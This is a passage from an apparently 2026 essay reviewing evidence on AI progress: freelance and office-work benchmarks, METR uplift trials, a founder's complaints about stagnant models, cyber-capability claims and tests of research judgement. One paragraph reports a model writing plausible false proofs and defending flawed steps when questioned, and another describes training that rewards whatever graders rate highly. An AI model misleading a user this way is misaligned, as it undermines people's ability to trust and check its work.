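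Epoch has already removed one task from its test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing the task was reasonable, but the test now leaves out something models can usually do. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, models will still appear unable to do the job, however many parts of it they have taken over. To track progress, we would also need to count the tasks Epoch has removed.

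Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which were at the top of Epoch's capability index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. A record on the index therefore doesn't guarantee acceptable work at Epoch. The newer models may still have been better at the work, because a model can satisfy many more items and still fall short of the standard.

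Epoch is one small research organisation that sets its own standard, and 11 tasks are too few to conclude much about office work in general. The test's advantage is that the people who wrote the standard also use it to judge each other's work.

### Freelance projects and specialist work

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork, including architecture, video, audio, 3D models and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, says the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI submission with the freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

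| Agent or model | Results published | Projects a client would accept | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | early 2026 | 4.2% | |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% | $150 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, calls the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% a significant improvement in the automation of online freelance work. Not all of the rise came from better models. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had three times the budget of the other two models, because its tokens cost more. These gains are still real, because customers can also use a reviewing agent and a larger budget.

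Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6%, higher than any other model, if it had failed the other 22.

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If this score is comparable with the July ones, the best agents went from succeeding on one project in six to two in five within about four months. Whether the scores are comparable depends on the graders and the budgets. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders in July, they scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as human reviewers did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times as high.

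An architecture project shows why AI graders were so generous. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model the client had asked for was flawed. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws. As 新智元 explains, grading this kind of work takes the same skills that the agents lack. In a more straightforward failure, Fable 5 designed a better ring than earlier models had, but it still looked unprofessional up close.

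The index also limits what we can conclude from METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, roughly the length of the median freelance project in the index, yet it completed only about 4% of the index's projects acceptably. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but that isn't reliably true across this wider range of work. Many of the projects require visual or audio work, where an agent may fail at something a professional could do in an hour.

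GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 1 November 2026, tests specialist work instead. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialised partners and cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise tests such as OpenAI's GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. They argue that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a top model, so people tracking frontier models should look at the fields where those models will have the most impact. A low score on GDPx is therefore not evidence that a model is bad at ordinary office work.

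Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. Less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3%, Fable 5.2 had 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon had 10.9%. The gap between Astra and Fable is about six tasks, which could easily be luck, but both are clearly ahead of Carbon.

These scores depend heavily on two decisions about what counts as success. In law and finance, GDPx normally gives no credit for partly correct work. This is appropriate if a client would have to redo a contract with one bad clause, but it hides progress, as a merge rate does. GDPx also counts a task as failed if a model's safety filters stop it from attempting the work, which mainly lowers the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and they consider both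 rankings defensible. The ranking that counts refusals is probably more useful to a biologist deciding which model to pay for, since a model that doesn't attempt the work is no help, while the other is better for judging what the models are capable of.

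## Do people get more done with newer models?

Work that people wouldn't accept as it stands can still be very useful to them. A programmer might fix a model's flawed draft in half the time it would take to write the code from scratch. But finding the flaws can also take longer than writing the code. Tests in which AI works alone can't distinguish these cases, because nobody has to fix or use the output.

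Uplift is how much more people get done, or how much faster they work, with an AI system than without it, or with a newer system than with an older one. The most direct way to measure it is to have people do real work under both conditions and time them.

### How an uplift trial works

People choose when to use AI, so comparing the tasks they did with it to the tasks they did without it doesn't show how much it helped. If programmers mostly give it easy tasks, those tasks will be quick whether or not the AI helped. An uplift trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing which tasks or people get the AI. The two groups are then about equal on average, so a difference in speed comes from either the AI or luck, and luck matters less in larger trials.

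Researchers also have to decide what counts as getting more done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out problems with earlier studies of programmers. Some laboratory experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56% with AI, but on artificial tasks. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. Studies of real work had found increases of 14–51% in measures such as lines of code and number of code changes. A programmer can raise both numbers without getting more done, by writing longer code than necessary and splitting one change into several.

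### The slowdown of 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR studied 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers, who were paid $150 an hour, worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They did real tasks that they had defined before they knew whether they could use AI.

Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

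Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, while outside economists had predicted a 39% cut and outside machine-learning experts 38%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

On these figures, a developer who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI would have guessed that it would take about 149 minutes without AI, when it would really have taken about 100. The developers reported all the times themselves, so their impression contradicted their own records. But the mistake was easy to make, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI.

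The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is strong evidence against the 20% saving the developers believed in. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the slowdown, which could have been close to zero.

The slowdown is strange because the developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had known when it would help and had cared only about speed, being allowed to use it couldn't have slowed them down on average. They may have preferred working with AI for other reasons, such as saving effort. But given what they believed afterwards, they probably often misjudged when it would save time.

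AI saves a programmer time on average only if its attempts are usable often enough to make up for the time spent instructing it and checking its work. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand, instructing the AI and checking its attempt takes c minutes, and the attempt is usable with probability p. If the programmer does the task by hand whenever the attempt is unusable, the expected time with AI is c + (1 − p) × h minutes. This is less than h only if p is greater than c/h. For a one-hour task with 15 minutes of instructing and checking, the AI saves time if more than 25% of its attempts are usable. If instructing and checking takes 45 minutes, more than 75% must be usable.

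Experts working on code they know well are quick by hand, and their projects' high standards make fewer of AI's attempts usable. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents of that period often wrote code for such projects that worked but wasn't easy to use as it was. So these developers were among the people AI was least likely to help. Earlier studies had also tended to find larger gains for less experienced workers.

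Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for 5, evidence against 6, and mixed or no evidence on the other 10. Many of those 5 were specific to the setting. The researchers warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would also slow these developers down.

### The follow-up and the people who stayed away

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks with the latest AI tools. The results came out in February 2026, in Becker, Rush and colleagues' *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026):

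| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up. The returning developers' result differs from the original by a little more than twice the standard error of the difference, so luck probably doesn't explain all of the change. But only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not be typical of the rest.

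*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) warns about posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR (2026) reports that 30–50% of those who did take part kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

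Leaving out a few such tasks can hide nearly all the benefit. If a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer doesn't submit the long task, the trial will show no effect.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long the original task had taken.

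METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than the estimates. This is probably right, but one source of error could make the estimates too high. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before language models. In its hypothetical example, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 takes 20 hours today without AI. If the task takes 5 hours with AI, a trial run now would show a fourfold speed-up, but the speed-up since 2024 would be only 1.6 times. The first figure is relevant to a company deciding whether to cancel its subscriptions, and the second to someone who wants to know how much more people get done than before.

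METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models, unlike those of early 2025, seem to speed developers up meaningfully. The direction of this change is fairly believable, but the data are very weak evidence of its size.

### Asking people, and reading their transcripts

Because trials without AI had become so difficult, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. In the results, published in May 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the gain is this large, with good reason, since participants in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

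Some personal accounts are more informative than a general feeling of speed. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls having to correct Anthropic's programming agent so often that it didn't clearly save time. With Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, he found that its first result was generally right. Willison didn't time any of this, but programmers are more likely to notice how often they have to correct an agent than how long the work would have taken without it. In the calculation above, suppose a task takes an hour without the agent and 45 minutes to instruct and check it. If p rose from 65% to 90%, the expected time with the agent would fall from 66 minutes to 51, so it would go from slowing the programmer down to speeding them up.

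METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR treats these figures as an upper bound because the transcripts include only work for which people chose to use Claude Code, some of which they might never have done by hand.

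A METR note on task substitution, also from May, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, which can differ widely. For example, an analyst might have spent an hour making a chart before AI cut that to half an hour and cut the time for an interactive version from 10 hours to 1. The analyst now spends the hour on an interactive chart, which the employer values 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one. The uplift is 2 on the old task, 10 on the new task and 2.5 in value. The transcript method would give an uplift of 10, although the employer gets only 2.5 times as much value from the hour.

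### Comparing a newer model with an older one

In November 2026, METR piloted a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose.) Each participant was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June.

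People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids the main problems with the earlier follow-up. People who like working with AI have no reason to stay away, because everyone gets a capable model. They can't hold back the tasks that AI helps with most, because METR chooses the task. The result also doesn't depend on estimates of how long the work would have taken, because METR can measure how fast the script runs.

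However, a speed-up can correspond to a small difference in results, because the easiest improvements to a script usually come first. Suppose the Opus group had cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 21 after 4.4 hours of work, and to 20 after eight. If the Fable group reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, its speed-up would be 1.8 times, but its script would be only one minute faster than the Opus group's at that point. Someone who could then move on to another task would gain 3.6 hours, but someone who had to keep improving the same script might gain very little.

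The pilot also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, people with Fable 5 would be about 2.7 times as fast as people without AI. If Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, they would be 1.8 times as fast.

METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its other research. The pilot covers only one task, which is favourable because the agent can check its own progress by running the script. We should expect a smaller speed-up on work where it's harder to tell whether a change is an improvement. Fable 5 is also more expensive to use than Opus 4.6, and measuring the speed-up in human hours leaves out that cost. Still, the pilot is better evidence than the 2025 trial of whether newer models help people more, because it compares two models directly.

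Testing many tasks would be fairly cheap. The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving engineers 50 fixed tasks that take about an hour each with AI, and estimates the cost at around $10,000 per new model. Using experts in valuable fields might cost ten times as much. The engineers' times would be compared with estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. These estimates are hard to get right, but their errors cancel out when two models are compared on the same tasks. Each model would need different engineers, since someone who has already solved a task would be faster the second time.

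### From single tasks to whole jobs

A large speed-up on one kind of task often produces a much smaller gain in total output. METR (2026) published a formula for this in July, for a researcher who divides their time between coding and everything else:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

U is the researcher's total uplift, β is the share of time they spent on coding before they had AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes the coding. The elasticity σ describes how easily extra coding can make up for less of the other work. If σ is 0, every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If it is high, the researcher can substitute one for the other, for example by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. This is what the formula gives if AI makes coding 10 times faster:

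| Elasticity σ | Total uplift if coding was half the job | Total uplift if coding was a fifth of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

(At σ = 1 the formula itself is undefined, but its value approaches g^β.)

METR doesn't know which elasticity is right for AI research, and the choice matters even more when comparing two models. If an old model makes coding 10 times faster and a new one makes it 20 times faster, a researcher who spends half their time coding gets 5% more done with the new model at an elasticity of 0, but 91% more at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0, the researcher could reasonably feel that the new model changed almost nothing, even though it doubled their coding speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI speeds up research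 inside an AI company, and this uncertainty affects such estimates too.

The time people spend checking limits the gain too. If it takes 15 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work on a one-hour task, even an agent that never fails can't make the person more than four times as fast. The gain can exceed that only if people trust the agent enough to check less. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues wrote that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores, possibly because people still have to check and fix its work. They expect the impact to grow a lot once models meet the standard for human work on more tasks, because people will then hand those tasks over completely.

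Limited adoption reduces the total further. If a fifth of all workers use AI for a third of their work, and do that part 1.8 times as fast, they save about 44% of the time on that part, but only about 3% of all workers' time. It's hard to judge adoption from counts of AI output. METR mentions that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in early 2026, but we can't tell from this how many of those changes people would otherwise have made themselves, or how valuable they were.

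A 3% gain would also be hard to detect in national statistics. Spread over three years, it would add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which often varies by that much from year to year in rich countries. Companies may also take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, and finishing a report in half the time doesn't raise output if the report then waits a week for approval. So the lack of a clear rise in national productivity is only weak evidence against large speed-ups on single tasks.

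## Why can a model score higher and feel no better to its users?

Instead of running trials, most people try a new model on their own work and notice whether it helps more than the old one. The start-up co-founder who saw almost no improvement in the spring of 2025 did this more carefully than most. Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, identifies the co-founder as Dean Valentine of ZeroPath and reports that Valentine's essay first appeared on the company's blog.

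Valentine and three friends started the company in June 2024. Their tool scans large codebases for security flaws, and they hoped it would replace much of the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their software. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, they switched to it from GPT-4o. The tool made fewer basic mistakes, estimated the severity of flaws better, and soon scored nearly full marks on the company's internal benchmark.

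The team then tried nearly every major new model. An October 2024 update of Sonnet helped a little and Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped even less. No other model made a significant difference, including OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The scanner kept improving, but through ordinary engineering. Most of the other start-up founders Valentine asked had also found that new models scored well on benchmarks but gave mediocre results in their own products.

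### Valentine's explanations and the replies

Valentine suspected that AI companies were partly cheating, since they had strong reasons to exaggerate and nearly all the tests they reported had public test data. One commenter replied that newer models also did better on tests run by Kagi, a paid search engine. GPT-4.5 scored 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Cheating can't easily explain those gains, because Kagi doesn't publish its questions.

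But GPT-4o scored 48% on the same test, above the Claude model that ZeroPath had found much better. The test seems to have had about 62 questions, so the gap is only three questions and could easily be luck. Still, nobody could have predicted from these scores which upgrade would matter most to ZeroPath.

A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company has several safeguards to keep test questions out of its training data. The employee also said that the company tries to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks, and that some overfitting is likely.

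Valentine's next explanation was that benchmarks don't track usefulness, because most of them look like exams. A person's IQ score helps predict how well they will do at work, partly because people don't train for the test, whereas AI companies do train for benchmarks. Valentine also bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam would still be unemployable as a software engineer. Even Claude Fable 5.2 is well short of saturating that exam, so the bet is still unsettled. An OpenAI employee who works on evaluation replied that the progress was real but narrow, with overwhelming evidence of large gains in mathematics and well-defined programming and weaker evidence for broader tasks. This seems to me an accurate description of early 2025, and in giving it the employee conceded much of Valentine's point about the tests.

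The last explanation was that companies train models to sound clever in conversation. ZeroPath's customers had more security alerts than they could handle, so they wanted to hear only about flaws that attackers could reach in running software. The models kept reporting "potential" problems even when given written instructions to report only reachable flaws. Someone chatting with a model can ignore a few doubtful warnings, but a tool that combines thousands of answers passes them all on to its customers. A commenter who worked on the same problem had largely solved it by making the model name the file, the line and an input that would trigger the flaw. Ordinary software then checked whether that input reached the line.

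Other replies questioned the measurements. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly saturated the internal benchmark, later models had little room to score higher. Saturation can't fully explain the result, though, because ZeroPath's developers didn't find many more bugs with the later models either. ZeroPath might also have tuned its harness to older models, and it hadn't tried GPT-4.5 because of the price. Valentine edited the essay after deciding that it exaggerated the difficulties, and described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as better but underwhelming.

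### Finding security flaws in 2026

Valentine had proposed finding security flaws as a test of whether models were improving beyond narrow programming tasks. By that test, a lot changed within a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Schneier writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic could publish few details at the time because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

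Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working way to attack it. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Some people saw no lead over GPT-5.5, partly because they looked at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

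The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities on public record were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. Walker (2026) adds in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* that curl's maintainers had already fixed nearly 170 issues after a researcher scanned it in late 2025 with ZeroPath's tool and other AI scanners.

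Walker works for ZeroPath, and the comparison in the title is unfair to Mythos Preview. If curl had 171 flaws that AI could find and the earlier scanners found 170, even a perfect scanner could find only one more. The result does show that older models in good harnesses could already find many flaws.

In March 2026, a reader asked under the essay whether Valentine still felt the same way. Someone who appears to be Valentine commented there that the situation was completely different and called the flaws that the latest Codex models were finding "crazy".

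Valentine may still have been right about the models released between August 2024 and March 2025, but this evidence shows that the plateau was temporary. The clearest gain was in building exploits, which wasn't ZeroPath's main difficulty. But that ability can also reduce the false alarms Valentine had complained about, because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks fewer false alarms are one of Mythos Preview's main advantages.

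The litmus test is also less general than Valentine thought. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, the former vulnerability researcher Thomas Ptacek suggests that the test's task may be the software problem best suited to language models. Models have many public examples to learn from, and they can try something, see what happens and try again. Progress on such work is weak evidence of progress on work without quick feedback.

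### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A real improvement may make little difference to tasks that a model could already do, or to tasks that are still far beyond it. Suppose a model's 50% time horizon doubles from 30 minutes to an hour. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, its success rate changes as follows:

| Length of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 35% | 50% |
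| 16 hours | 5% | 8% |

Someone with one-hour tasks will probably notice the new model, while the other two may not. One commenter offered a similar explanation for ZeroPath's experience, since a professional would need much more than an hour to understand a large codebase and find its weak points.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reached a similar conclusion about Claude Fable 5.2 a week after its release. Mowshowitz didn't find it noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes and still preferred Opus for editing, but recommended Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks and saw its score on the Remote Labor Index as proof that it could do things that had been impossible before. Someone who never gives a model such tasks could use both for months and correctly report no difference.

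The same effect can make a small improvement feel large. Willison (2026) wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had passed a threshold beyond which many harder programming problems became solvable.

### Answers that users can't grade

Goedecke points out that people usually have to do a piece of work themselves to know whether a model did it well. He often gives an agent a task that he is also working on, which is a good but slow test. Quick tests are less informative. For example, Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. If one model puts the feet on the pedals correctly and another adds spokes to the wheels, it's hard to say which is better.

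A researcher who used several models for mathematics in 2025 found that o3-pro wrote false proofs that looked good on a quick read. When the researcher questioned a doubtful step, the model often defended it with another flawed argument. Someone who only skimmed these proofs would overrate the model. But o3-pro also sometimes produced exactly the idea the researcher needed, so someone who had spent a day finding an error might underrate it.

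People can also mistake a pleasant manner for intelligence. Willison quotes Thane Ruthenis, who suspected in March 2025 that people loved one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly for its better personality. Ruthenis had at first found the summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research tool dense and intelligent, then realised that most of them were poor. After such a disappointment, people are more suspicious of the next model, even if it is better.

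A model's manner can't explain everything, though. The mathematics researcher replied to Ruthenis that a nicer personality doesn't produce correct formulas, and that people who bring the same serious problem to each new model are harder to fool.

### Improvements in the harness

ZeroPath's customers got a much better scanner while its developers saw little improvement in the models. Users see only the combined result of model and harness, so they can easily credit the model for a better harness or blame it for a worse one. Some programmers found Claude 3.7 Sonnet much worse in the code editor Cursor than in Anthropic's own harness, and one of them spent hours rewriting Cursor's instructions to make the model usable there.

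A good harness can also hide a model's improvement. Suppose an old model gets 20% of answers wrong and the harness catches three quarters of the mistakes, so 5% of answers reach the user wrong. A new model gets only 10% wrong, but the harness was already catching all the mistakes that the new model avoids, so the user still sees 5%. The developers could now simplify the harness, but they won't discover this just by swapping the models and comparing results.

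Something like this seems to have happened with security flaws. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever recalls that finding serious bugs with AI used to require elaborate scaffolding, but people can now ask a standard programming agent to find a crash in a piece of software. Walker says harnesses still matter. When ZeroPath simply showed Claude Opus 4.6 single functions and asked whether they were vulnerable, the model found about 28.5% of the known flaws, with many false alarms and unstable results. Walker has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since ZeroPath sells a harness.

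### Rising expectations and real faults

People tend to give better models harder work. On METR's curve, success depends only on the ratio between the model's horizon and the length of the task. If a user doubles the length of their tasks every time the horizon doubles, the failure rate stays the same, even though the user gets more done.

A model can even seem to get worse without changing. *A hypothesis on why people say models get dumber* (2026) suggests that programmers are impressed when a model quickly adds features to a small project, then disappointed when the project grows large and the same model gets lost in it. This is plausible, but the post offers no data.

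Sometimes the service really has got worse. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an hour's break | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
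| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

At first, Anthropic's staff didn't reproduce the faults in their own use or in tests. Two unrelated experiments had partly hidden the bug. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance on a test with 200 questions.

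In a post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) concludes that the complaints had real causes outside the models themselves. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A benchmark run through the API would have shown no decline, even though Claude Code users were right that their agent had got worse. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic found every cause, and the account doesn't show that complaints about other models at other times were justified.

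### What experience is good evidence for

Users' personal experience is good evidence of whether a model, in the harness they use, is useful for their own work. It can also reveal faults that a company's tests miss, and large changes in what a model can do. If an agent used to fail at a task nearly every time and now nearly always succeeds, a user can notice the change in a handful of attempts.

Smaller improvements are much harder to notice. Suppose a new model succeeds on 80% of someone's tasks and the old one on 70%. If the person tries each model on 20 similar tasks, the new one will do no better than the old one in nearly 30% of such comparisons. Experience is also a poor guide to time saved, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

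One person's experience also can't establish how fast AI is improving in general. While Valentine's scanner was gaining almost nothing from new models, a commenter at a market research firm reported that AI tools had gone in about six months from being worth an hour's training to automating about half of the firm's work. Both reports could easily be accurate. The founders who agreed with Valentine are not fully independent evidence, because they were all building products around the same few models during the same months.

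## Are models improving at judgement as well as at checkable tasks?

Researchers call a task verifiable if software can check the result quickly and automatically. Attacking software is verifiable because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and so is writing code that has tests or a formal proof. A lot of valuable work isn't verifiable. For example, a scientist who picks a research direction may not learn for years whether it was a good choice. Judgement is the ability to choose well when no quick or automatic check exists, and we may learn little about it from progress on verifiable tasks.

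### Why training favours checkable work

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. A model might attempt a programming task 16 times, and software tests each attempt. If three attempts pass, the training process adjusts the model so that the choices it made in those three become more likely. Developers repeat this with many thousands of other tasks.

This requires many attempts and a fast way to score them. If a check takes a minute, one machine can score about 500,000 attempts in a year. If the only way to check a research direction is to follow it for a year, a research team can score one, and the score will depend partly on luck.

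Companies can have people or another model grade such work instead. The grades arrive quickly, but training then rewards whatever the grader rates highly. If graders tend to prefer confident, well-written proposals, the model will learn to write those, whether or not the research would work.

We should therefore expect the fastest progress in areas like programming and mathematics, as in the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration. Reasoning models had improved on these roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But a fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it also tests programming and software can score it. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suspects that companies haven't trained for such conditions. If so, progress depends on what companies train for, and a task can be checkable without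 improving quickly. (Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed an acceleration.)

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern among agents inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary's actions.

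### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that test judgement more directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. To design a good evaluation, a model must decide which ability is worth measuring, and no program can check whether it chose well.

METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements can presumably be true, because a design can be good enough to pass without being one that METR wants to use. METR's ratings are more informative about progress because they compare newer models with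 older ones.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had earlier used similar material, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, for one of the five tasks on which it tested Opus 5.5 before its release.

The ratings for evaluation design improved, but we can't calculate a growth rate from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to read every answer, which limits how many they can assess, and their standards may change from year to year.

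*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. The estimate for a human expert was 77%, and random guessing would score 50%. With 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's score is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was probably better than chance and very likely worse than the experts. With little reasoning effort, it scored only 48%.

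A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had written little and couldn't search the web. Both may have given their opinions without much thought. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research would succeed. The experts hardly agreed with each other at first. The 77% figure is for pairs they felt strongly about, after they had discussed their disagreements.

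In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam calculated a gap of a factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work, which is about 18 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Weak judgement is probably not the only cause.

### A test on which a model beat the experts

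Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got a much more impressive result. They divide research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and their benchmark tests everything except the choice of problem. It consists of eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt works as follows:

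1. The model reads the task and describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single AI chip.
3. The model reads the results and designs the next experiment.
4. The attempt ends when the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time, or after 120 hours in total.

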